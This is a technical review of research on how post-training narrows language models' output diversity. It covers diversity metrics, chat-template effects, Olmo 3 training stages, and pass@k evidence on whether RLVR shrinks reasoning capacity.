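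Loosening the cutoff can let in invalid tokens. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the 14 language models they studied do not reliably rank valid tokens above invalid ones. Any cutoff based on rank must therefore exclude some valid continuations or admit some invalid ones. Higher temperatures may add variety only in minor respects. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports that, in one model trained for the study to write diverse stories, raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.2 slightly increased the variety of names, style and tone but left genre largely unchanged.

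### Chat templates

Tuned models usually receive a request inside a chat template, a fixed format with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, gave five instruction-tuned models the same requests with and without the template. They kept the weights and sampling settings the same. For one task, they drew ten continuations of each of 512 short stories and measured the average embedding distance:

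| Model | With template | Without template |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Across the nine tasks, answers were more varied without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. When the researchers asked for random news 1,024 times, requests with the template produced mostly science headlines, while bare requests also produced sport, health and politics. Even plain-text labels for the speakers reduced variety. Raising the temperature increased variety in both formats, but much less with the template.

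A study that gives the base model a bare prompt and the tuned model a chat template therefore changes both the model and the prompt format. Like janus's Python sessions, the experiment also shows that a tuned model can give narrow answers in one format and varied ones in another, so a low diversity score under a template does not establish that the model has lost the alternatives.

Some of the added variety may consist of worse answers. After Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters using the template, it solved 39% of a set of school mathematics problems with the template but only 24% without it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found no such trade-off. Its tuned models generally scored lower on both diversity and quality with a conversation format than when they continued a text.

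### Errors that count as variety

Nonsense can score well on many measures of diversity. In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) trained four small models from scratch, three of them with a bonus for high entropy. The share of distinct four-word sequences was 0.28 without the bonus and 0.80 with the strongest bonus. But perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, was also higher, at 787 compared with 48. A perplexity of 787 roughly means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 787 equally likely tokens. Mahapatra considers the strongest bonus the best setting overall, but these results could also come from a model that has learned to write badly.

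In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) gave credit only for valid answers when measuring diversity. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input, and two programs counted as the same if all their results matched. Preference-tuned models often looked less diverse on measures that ignored quality, but the same models produced more variety than base or SFT models when only valid programs earned credit.

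This was because many more of their programs worked. Among valid programs alone, the preference-tuned models' output was less varied. In a made-up case, a base model writes 100 programs, of which ten work, all distinct, while a tuned model writes 100, of which 80 work but only 30 are distinct. The tuned model gives a user three times as many usable options. Testing whether tuning has narrowed the range of successful methods instead requires comparing equal numbers of working programs from each model.

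The pairwise version of this measure has its own flaw, because it counts a valid program and a broken one as different. A model that wrote the same valid program half the time and broken code the other half would score about 0.5 out of 1, despite producing only one distinct valid program.

### One prompt or many

Stasaski and Hearst note that dialogue researchers traditionally generated one answer per prompt and measured variety over the whole test set. This score mixes the variety of answers to one prompt with the differences between prompts. Overall entropy, *H*(*Y*), also combines the two, whereas per-prompt entropy, *H*(*Y*|*X*), measures only the variety of answers to a given prompt.

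In the earlier example of four situations, the policy that always gave the fitting answer and the one that guessed at random would both have a pooled Vendi score of about 4. If the score were calculated separately for each situation, the first policy would score 1 and the second about 4. Kirk and Mediratta distinguish "per-input" from "cross-input" diversity, and a study needs to measure both to tell such policies apart.

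### Comparing a model with a target

A diversity score alone cannot show that a model's answers are too narrow, because the right amount of variety depends on the task. To judge whether they are too narrow, researchers have to choose a target distribution (the spread that the answers ought to have), such as the distribution of answers in a human population or probabilities stated in the prompt.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* took human answers as its target. It measured the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, and divided the model's value by the human value. If people split 70 to 30 on a question, two of them agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A model that splits 95 to 5 has a collision probability of about 0.91 and a ratio of 1.56, so it is too narrow. A model that splits evenly has a ratio of 0.86,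 so it is too varied, or over-dispersed. A ratio of 1 shows only that the amount of variety is right, because a model that split 30 to 70 would also get 1 while favouring the answer that fewer people chose.

The researchers tested four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on questions from three opinion surveys. They asked each model to answer as a person with a given age, sex, education and other characteristics, and calculated the probability it gave each option. They compared these probabilities with human answers for about 34,000 combinations of question and demographic group, each with at least 60 respondents. Then they fine-tuned the models on individual people's answers. The median ratios before and after were:

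| Model | General Social Survey (US) | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b | 2.11 → 1.00 | 2.42 → 1.00 | 2.05 → 0.99 |
| gemma-3-4b | 2.28 → 1.01 | 2.92 → 1.01 | 2.53 → 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99 → 0.99 | 1.04 → 1.02 | 1.10 → 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61 → 1.00 | 2.02 → 1.01 | 1.77 → 1.01 |

Three models started out much too narrow, while Qwen3.5-2B was already close to the human level. With more than about 3,000 examples, every median stayed within 10% of that level. Training on fewer examples could make the match with people worse, and Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on the General Social Survey rose to 2.22 at one point. With the full training data, the models also matched people's choices better. The median share of probability that would have to move to reproduce the human answers fell from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11. The ratios stayed close to 1 when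 the researchers compared the models with people whose answers were not used in training.

Two of four models showed over-dispersion in a test on programming-contest problems. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem, and the researchers compared the programs' structure with that of accepted human solutions. A ratio below 1 means the model's programs varied more than the human ones. Before fine-tuning, the Qwen models had median ratios of 0.74 and 0.84, and the Gemma models had 1.04 and 1.64. After fine-tuning on human solutions, all four were between 0.92 and 1.00.

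The evidence that the Qwen models were too varied is weaker than these ratios suggest. Before fine-tuning, only 43% of one model's outputs and 14% of the other's were readable as Python, and the comparison left out the rest. The human programs had all passed the contest's tests, but the models' programs only had to be readable, so failed attempts may account for some of the extra variety. Default sampling settings also differed between models.

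All four models had already gone through instruction tuning, so the study does not show whether that tuning had reduced the variety of their answers. It does show that further SFT can increase that variety as well as reduce it, even when it trains only added weights amounting to less than 1% of the model's size. But the training examples supplied the human answers, so the improvement does not show whether the models had already learned them.

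## Comparisons of models before and after tuning

The most direct way to measure loss of variety is to sample from the same model before and after each stage of training. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) examined every stage of the RLHF process. They found less variety after RLHF than after SFT, both among answers to one prompt and across answers to different prompts.

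The fall in variety across prompts is the more troubling result, because it may mean that the model responds less to what people ask. Or the model may only have adopted one style for everything, which would matter less.

Later papers disagreed about which stage of tuning caused the loss of variety, as the review of earlier work in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* shows. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* attributed the loss in creative tasks to the reward step. *Mind the Gap* found that variety in storytelling fell most at DPO, while Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, attributed the loss on reasoning problems to SFT. These findings could all be right, because the papers studied different tasks and models trained on different data.

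### Similar answers from different models

The best-known study of repetitive answers, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), looks only at finished models. The team collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chat logs and chose 100 of them. They tested more than 70 models and report 25 in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times, and the team used embeddings to measure how similar those 50 answers were, on a scale where 1 means the same. The average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of the combinations of model and request.

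Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two Qwen models produced the same nine words. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most of the answers compared it to a river.

Jiang and colleagues note that answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but that this is not a proper baseline, since any two answers to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a better baseline using answers from 43 of the original models. They measured the similarity between pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, so a score of 0.8 is not far above what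 two answers with different ideas would typically get.

Between 20% and 32% of these different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how the team decided that two ideas were different. In the original study, 61% of all pairs did, even with sampling settings meant to increase variety. So some convergence remains, but it is much weaker than it appears in the comparison with unrelated requests.

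A river appears in 90% of the metaphors for time from the 43 models, so their answers are concentrated. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody has established how often they would do so if given the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

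*Artificial Hivemind* also cannot show that tuning caused the sameness, because it includes no base models. It lists pretraining data, alignment, memorization and contamination with other models' output as possible causes.

### Three training routes from one base model

Olmo 3 allows a cleaner test because its developers released the model at every stage of training, along with the data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras of the University of Sheffield, compares 13 of these versions. One is the base model. Three are versions of the reasoning model, Think, and three are versions of the ordinary chat model, Instruct, each saved after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. The other six, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

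Each version answered every prompt 16 times, at the same temperature, on 15 tasks that included summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and contested questions. Most tasks had about 500 prompts. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the researchers removed this reasoning to compare only the final answers.

Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training on different data. Think's SFT examples all came from two other models. Instruct started from the Think model after SFT and trained on another 2.2 million examples, which came from more sources and contained no written reasoning. The table shows how much average embedding distance each stage removed or restored, as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

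| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Vendi score expresses the variety in a set of answers as an equivalent number of completely different answers. For sets of 16 answers, the average score was 3.4 for the base model and about 1.8 for the final Think and Instruct models.

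These results help explain why earlier papers attributed the loss of variety to different stages. Think lost most of its variety in SFT, which left less for DPO to remove, while Instruct had more variety before DPO and lost more during it. SFT can also increase variety. The second round of SFT raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base level, recovering about two-fifths of what the first round had removed.

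Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the data, especially Think's reliance on two teachers. Schaffelder and Gatt offer some support in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, where they found that fine-tuning on synthetic data from diverse sources can preserve the variety of a model's outputs. But the Olmo 3 comparison cannot isolate the effect of the number of teachers, because the two sets of examples also differed in content and format, and Instruct began from a model whose outputs had already become less varied. The data also made little difference to the final result, since both routes ended at about the same level of variety. The comparison covers only one family of fairly small models.

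RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence for skipping SFT and DPO, because these models kept the base model's variety partly by changing so little from it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model's first answer was right 56% of the time. The RL-Zero models ranged from 50% to 61%, compared with 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think.

Stories show the same trade-off. Think and Instruct kept 37% of the base model's diversity, but a language model judge preferred their stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. The RL-Zero models kept about all of the diversity and won about half of their comparisons. A reader who wants one story is therefore probably better off with Think or Instruct, but will notice how alike their stories are after reading 16.

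The researchers also tested whether the Think models' answers were alike because the models reasoned first. They made the models skip the reasoning and answer directly, and concluded that this restored no variety on any task. Their figures support this conclusion for 12 of the 15 tasks, where the final model's average distance rose by at most 0.05 and sometimes fell. On the three summarisation tasks, however, the distance roughly doubled. For summaries of Reddit posts, it rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The judge rated these summaries much lower, so some of the recovered variety may have been mistakes.

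### Removed errors and real narrowing

Part of any fall in diversity comes from removing wrong answers, and the rest comes from correct answers becoming more alike.

Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects on six tasks where a program can check the answers. They measured average distance twice, once among all answers (*D*ₐ) and once among correct answers only (*D*_c). The share of the fall that counts as real narrowing is

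$$\frac{D_c(\text{base})-D_c(\text{tuned})}{D_a(\text{base})-D_a(\text{tuned})}$$

The paper's text puts this share at 83% on IFEval, a test of instructions with checkable format rules. It gives 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and under 10% for HumanEval, another programming test. The distances in the paper's appendix allow the same calculation for the final Instruct model:

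| Task | All answers, base → Instruct | Correct answers, base → Instruct | Real narrowing, calculated | Real narrowing, as stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% | 83% |
| MATH algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% | 57–64% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
| MATH geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% | 57–64% |
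| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% | under 10% |

Most of the gaps between the last two columns are small, and averaging over more models could explain them. The exception is MBPP, where the final Think model gives 65%, also far from 38%. Since 38 is 100 minus 62, the text may have swapped the share due to real narrowing with the share due to removed errors. A separate measure of code structure also points to substantial narrowing on MBPP. Among correct programs, the average structural difference fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think.

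The HumanEval figure is also weak because the two models are measured on different sets of problems. Distance among correct answers can only be measured on problems that a model solved at least twice. Instruct solved 98% of the HumanEval problems at least once, but the base model solved only 14% in 16 attempts, so the base model's figure comes from at most 23 of the 164 problems. Those are probably the easiest, where correct programs tend to look alike anyway.

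On IFEval the bias is probably in the opposite direction. The checking program tests only whether an answer follows rules about format, so a rambling or irrelevant reply can pass. If tuning removes such replies, the calculation counts their loss as real narrowing. The 83% is therefore best read as an upper estimate of how much useful variety disappeared.

The mathematics figures are the most reliable, because the base model solved many of the problems. On GSM8K, about half of the base model's answers were correct, and those correct answers had a Vendi score of 1.7. Nearly all of Think's answers were correct, but they scored only 1.3. Having more correct answers should, if anything, have raised Think's score, so its correct answers were more alike. It is less clear how much this matters, because embedding distance does not distinguish between two methods of solving a problem and two ways of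 writing up the same method.

### When sampling more answers helps

A practical reason to want variety is majority voting, in which a user samples many answers and takes the most common one. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but raised Think's by only 0.4 points. Even so, Think was more accurate with one answer than the base model was with 16.

Voting can help one model more than another even if both are right half of the time. One model might answer every question correctly on half of its attempts, with wrong answers that are all different. With 16 votes, the right answer will nearly always be the most common, so voting raises its accuracy to nearly 100%. Another model might always be right on half of the questions and repeat the same wrong answer to each of the others, so voting leaves its accuracy at 50%.

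Karouzos and colleagues credit the gain from voting to diversity among correct solutions. They compare an RL-Zero model with Think without its reasoning, both of which were right about 49% of the time on MATH algebra. The RL-Zero model's correct solutions were twice as diverse, and it gained 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for Think. This shows that diversity and the gain go together, but varied correct solutions cannot cause the gain, because voting counts only final answers and all correct solutions end in the same one. Voting succeeds when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. Diversity among correct solutions may indicate how widely the wrong answers vary.

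Even as a marker it can fail, as results on CRUXEval show. In this test, models have to predict what a short program will output:

| Model | First answer right | Right after voting | Right at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 16% | 36% | 61% |
| Instruct | 18% | 21% | 76% |
| Think | 16% | 29% | 66% |

Tuning barely improved first answers, and the tuned models did worse than the base model after voting. Instruct did worse because the right answer seldom got the most votes, even though it appeared at least once on 76% of the problems. Its final answers must therefore have differed a good deal from one attempt to the next, so lost variety doesn't seem to explain the result. Instruct's average distance did fall from 0.239 to 0.062, but the embedding model probably scored its answers as nearly identical because they differed only in a number or a word.

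Voting can also lower accuracy. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite a popular misconception, and every Olmo 3 version did badly on it. Voting lowered Think's accuracy from 8.6% to 6.9%. The paper attributes this to diversity collapse, which amplifies the error because the model keeps repeating the misconception. However, voting also lowered the base model's accuracy, from 10.0% to 8.6%, and the largest fall, from 12.2% to 8.2%, was in an RL-Zero model that had kept about 99% of the base model's diversity on this task. If all 16 samples repeat the misconception, voting changes nothing. Voting lowers accuracy when the misconception is the most common answer but some samples are right, because the vote discards the right answers.

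Lost variety makes such an error harder to notice. On TruthfulQA, the Vendi score fell from 3.8 for the base model to 1.5 for Think, so a user who asks Think the same question several times is less likely to see answers that disagree.

### The case that tuning removes little of value

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that much of the apparent loss of variety is harmless. In their account, tuning removes irrelevant and unhelpful answers and combines points from several base-model answers into one longer answer. For example, when asked how to deal with a noisy neighbour, a base model might suggest talking to the neighbour in one sample, buying earplugs in another and writing to the landlord in a third. A tuned model might list all three every time. Its answers would hardly vary, but a person who asked only once would learn more.

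The measures that Karouzos and colleagues used would count this as collapse, because they compare whole answers and do not measure the range of ideas within each one. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that a model could look collapsed while keeping the viewpoints that matter, or give widely varied answers while dropping some viewpoints. They think both sides are partly right, to an extent that depends on the task.

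Combining several ideas in one answer works for advice and for questions with several defensible views, but not for stories, because a single story can't have every possible ending. The same is true of names, jokes and metaphors.

Shypula and colleagues instead defend tuning by arguing that their preference-tuned models wrote so many more working programs than base models that they offered more usable variety. Olmo 3 fits this pattern on HumanEval, where the base model solved few problems, but not on MBPP. There, the base model and Instruct each solved a little over half of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. On the problems they solved at least twice, the Vendi score of the correct programs was 1.9 for the base model and 1.3 for Instruct. Whether tuning increases usable variety seems to depend on how often the base model failed. If it rarely succeeded, almost any improvement adds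 options, but if it already succeeded fairly often, the loss of variety among successes can outweigh the gain.

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Output Homogenization Is Task Dependent*, argue that sameness should be judged by task. A mathematics problem should get the same final answer every time, although the method may vary, while stories should differ in plot and setting. On this view, good tuning would remove variety from mathematical answers but keep it in stories and responses to contested questions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* cites the paper for the finding that current methods cannot preserve diversity selectively.

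For the Olmo 3 base model, for example, the average distance between answers was 0.408 on PRISM, a set of prompts that includes topics on which people reasonably disagree, and 0.145 among correct solutions to geometry problems, which have a single right answer. Both figures were 0.091 for the final Think model, so after tuning, its answers varied no more on PRISM than its correct solutions did on geometry.

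The PRISM results look less bleak on the contradiction measure, which is above 1 when answers contradict each other more than they agree. The base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. Think's answers had become more similar in topic and phrasing but still made conflicting claims. The researchers could not tell whether these conflicts reflected a range of views or only inconsistency. To find out, someone would have to read the answers and record the position each one takes.

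### Narrow defaults and missing abilities

Olmo 3 Think was less varied than its base model but better at mathematics, so its low diversity was not a sign of weak ability. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it kept only 30% of the base model's diversity, while accuracy rose from 56% to 93%. The weakest Olmo 3 model on these problems was among the most varied. This does not show that narrowing is beneficial, because the training that reduced variety also taught the model to solve more problems. A version trained in the same way but with its variety intact might have done even better. Comparing models before and after tuning cannot settle this, because tuning changes many things at once.

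Such comparisons also record what a model does when the user asks for nothing in particular. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, call this the model's default behaviour and distinguish it from the ability to take another perspective on request. For example, recommending recipes with animal products is a reasonable default if the model switches once it learns that the user is vegan, and a defect if it does not. A hundred meat recipes given in response to a bare request for dinner ideas would not show whether the model can switch.

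Similarly, a model that ends every story happily may have lost the ability to write a tragedy, or it may still write a good one when asked. A single request for a tragedy might show which is true, but more samples from the original prompt will not.

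## Tests of reasoning by repeated sampling

To find out whether a model has lost an ability or only stopped showing it by default, researchers can set it the same problem many times and check whether any answer is right. They measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so

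$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Researchers then average this over a set of problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

Suppose that tuning raises a model's success rate on an easy problem from 0.3 to 0.9 and lowers it on a hard problem from 0.02 to 0.001:

| Attempts | Base: easy | Base: hard | Base: average | Tuned: easy | Tuned: hard | Tuned: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.45 |
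| 7 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.007 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.61 |

With one attempt, the tuned model does almost three times as well. The base model overtakes it at seven attempts and is far ahead by 256. All of that lead comes from the hard problem, where tuning lowered the success rate per attempt by less than two percentage points.

In practice nobody knows *p*. Researchers draw *n* answers, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate what share of all possible selections of *k* answers would include at least one of them:

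$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If one of 256 sampled answers is correct, the estimate of pass@128 is 0.5. Results at large *k* therefore often depend on a few correct answers.

A high pass@k is directly useful only when something can pick out the right answer, such as a set of tests for a program. Otherwise a user needs a method like majority voting, which discarded some of Olmo 3's right answers. Researchers can still use pass@k to find abilities that a single answer would not show.

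### Base models that overtake their tuned versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made pass@k central to the debate over RLVR with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared four base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, 14B and 32B, with public versions trained with RLVR without prior SFT. They used six sets of problems, ranging from school exercises to AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, and sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem.

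The tuned models scored higher at small *k*, but the base models passed them when *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at *k* = 128. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming and in problems with images, but the starting models in those tests had already gone through instruction tuning or SFT, so the results do not compare a base model with a tuned one.

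The models also solved mostly the same problems before and after tuning. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its tuned version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the tuned model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not solved.

In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model themselves and followed it on 821 problems that they had kept out of training:

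| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 hardly changed. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points but lowered pass@256 by 4.4. The team also tried six reinforcement learning algorithms on the same task. The resulting models' pass@256 ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, so some matched the base model's pass@256 while more than doubling its accuracy.

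The tuned model's less random output explains only part of the gap. RLVR had lowered the model's entropy, so Yue and colleagues raised its sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. On one set of competition problems, this meant raising the temperature from 0.6 to 0.9, which roughly doubled the entropy. The tuned model then did slightly better than before at large *k*, but still worse than the base model.

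### From fewer solved problems to a smaller capacity

Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes models find known solutions more efficiently but leaves their reasoning capacity no larger, and often smaller. To get there from the crossing curves, one has to accept several premises:

1. A problem is beyond a model if the model fails every one of a few hundred attempts.
2. A correct final answer shows that the model reasoned correctly.
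3. The gaps at large *k* are real and do not come from chance or from the settings of the test.
4. A lower average means that the model gained no new abilities.
5. The loss comes from RLVR as such, and longer or different training would not avoid it.

The first is a practical convention. In the example above, the tuned model fails on the hard problem in 77% of sets of 256 attempts, yet it can still solve the problem. Yue and colleagues also acknowledge the opposite difficulty, that even random text would contain the right answer given an astronomical number of attempts. Pass@k therefore measures what a model can find within a set number of attempts, which is less permanent than the word "capacity" suggests.

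The sampling settings can also affect the results. Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p cutoff of 0.95, as did most later studies. These settings remove more from a narrow distribution than from a broad one, so they may stop the tuned model from ever producing a solution that it would otherwise produce rarely.

Another result in the same paper counts against treating narrow outputs as a sign of smaller capacity. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was trained by SFT on solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and its pass@k was well above its base model's at every *k* tested. Olmo 3 Think's training also began with SFT on other models' solutions, and that stage removed 62% of its base model's diversity. Olmo 3 Think is a different model, and the experiment did not measure the distilled model's diversity. But if such training generally narrows outputs, as it did in Olmo 3,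 a model can become less varied and still solve more problems at large *k*.

### Lucky answers

Pass@k counts a right answer as correct even when the reasoning behind it is bad, and lucky guesses have more effect on the score as *k* grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random would have a pass@1 of 0.1% but a pass@1024 of 64%.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the base models' success at large *k* comes from correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by RLVR, and counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the written reasoning were correct. A separate 8-billion-parameter language model checked each piece of reasoning several times, and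 the researchers inspected some of its verdicts by hand.

The base model caught up with the tuned model on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the tuned model stayed clearly ahead on the stricter measure for every *k* up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. The 2025 problems are the better test because they appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

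Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the answer can improve reasoning. Sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does, so among many attempts at the same problem, the soundly reasoned ones score above average and training makes them more likely. But flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer gets the same reward. When the team repeated the training, the model came to answer most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, though a substantial share of those answers still contained reasoning mistakes.

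The advantage was less apparent on two easier sets of problems, which the base model could already solve within a few attempts, and absent on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute the Minerva result to the test's many physics questions and free-form answers, which differ from the model's training problems. The study covers only one pair of models, and its judge may be more likely to accept the orderly style of reasoning that RLVR encourages.

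Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read some of the solutions themselves. They looked at 2024 AIME problems that a model solved in less than 5% of attempts, excluding those it could guess without reasoning. The base model produced at least one sound solution to five of six such problems (they set aside a seventh as ambiguous), and the tuned model to four of six. On school mathematics, the base model did so for 24 of 25 problems and the tuned model for 23 of 25. These samples are small, but they show that the base model's rare successes were often genuine. Luck is also a poor explanation for the programming results, because an answer has to pass a set of tests.

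### Chance and length limits

The evidence for these crossings may be weaker than the graphs suggest. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, points out that estimates at neighbouring values of *k* reuse the same answers, so separate error bars at each *k* cannot establish that two curves cross. Yang's test requires the tuned model to be significantly ahead at some smaller *k* and significantly behind at a larger one, after correcting for testing every *k* at once.

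Yang applied this to nine public RLVR models, including the four that Yue and colleagues had used as their main evidence in mathematics. The curves crossed in all four, at between 25 and 74 attempts. Three of the crossings were not statistically significant, and the fourth was significant only before correcting for the number of models tested.

Those crossings may still have been real, because with 1,000 problems the test often misses small losses. Yang estimated that, for one model, the test would detect a real loss only 21% of the time. Two of the unconfirmed gaps, at 1.7 and 2.1 points, were about as large as others that Yang later confirmed under better conditions.

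A limit on the length of answers can also create or hide a crossing. If a model reaches the limit before giving its final answer, the attempt counts as wrong, and this happens more often to models that ramble. Yang ran DeepScaleR, an RLVR model with 1.5 billion parameters, and its starting model on the same 1,000 problems with three limits:

| Limit (tokens) | Starting model's answers cut off | DeepScaleR's answers cut off | Crossing |
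|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | None |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | Visible but not significant |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | Significant |

The tight limit lowered the starting model's scores, which hid its advantage at large *k*. It also inflated DeepScaleR's lead on the first attempt, which was 19 points at the lowest limit and 8 at the highest.

For a cleaner comparison, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems from outside DeepScaleR's training set and used the highest limit. DeepScaleR led its starting model by 7.6 points at *k* = 1 and trailed it by 2.0 at *k* = 128. ProRL, another model of the same size, led its starting model by 11.4 points at *k* = 1 and trailed it by 2.1 at *k* = 128. Both reversals were significant. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no significant loss, and one was still slightly ahead at *k* = 128. All four started from models already trained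 by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the experiment isolates the effect of RLVR but does not include a base model.

Yang did start from a base model in another experiment, which compared SFT with four variants of GRPO. GRPO is a common RLVR algorithm that scores each answer against the average for a group of answers to the same problem. On 3,000 new problems, all four GRPO models fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. The SFT model stayed ahead throughout. RLVR therefore causes losses in some models but not all, and the losses in the public models are not very large.

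### Problems that become locked

A small average loss can hide large changes in how often a model solves individual problems. ProRL's starting model solved two of the 2024 AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After RLVR, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

Yang found that RLVR made hard problems easier on average. The losses at large *k* came from the 2% to 3% of problems that the starting model could solve and the tuned model could not. The tuned model kept giving the same wrong answer to each of these problems, often the one the starting model had given most frequently. More than 99% of the attempts reached a final answer normally, so length limits did not cause the failures. When Yang gave the tuned model the opening of a correct solution, up to 4,096 tokens long, it still failed to complete most of these problems correctly.

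This is the best evidence so far that narrowing can involve more than a changed default. If a model had only stopped choosing a method, it should do well once it is started on that method. On most of the locked problems, even a long start was not enough. But the damage affected few problems, and a general measure of output diversity would not detect it reliably, because a model that repeats one answer may be locked onto an error or may have learned the solution.

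*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the losses from RLVR are concentrated in problems that the base model rarely solves. The way RLVR samples during training helps explain this. It uses small groups of answers, which may contain no correct solution to such a problem. Training then often gives no direct support to the correct method, while training on other problems can make the model less likely to use it.

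### Gains hidden by losses

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k falls at large *k* but deny that this shows a failure to learn. Their argument begins with the number of attempts that a model makes at each problem during training, which is commonly eight. If one of the eight is right, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 is

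$$1-\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{256}\approx 1-1.4\times10^{-15}$$

Measured by pass@256, the model has already solved the problem. More training on the problem can raise pass@1 but not pass@256, which is already at its maximum, and it may make other solutions less likely.

One success in eight attempts gives only an estimate of the true success rate. A model will occasionally solve a problem once in eight attempts even when its true success rate is 0.001, which gives a pass@256 of just 23%. Chen and colleagues allow for this uncertainty in a second calculation. On average, a given increase in the success rate still raises pass@256 over 30 times as much when all eight attempts have failed as when one has succeeded.

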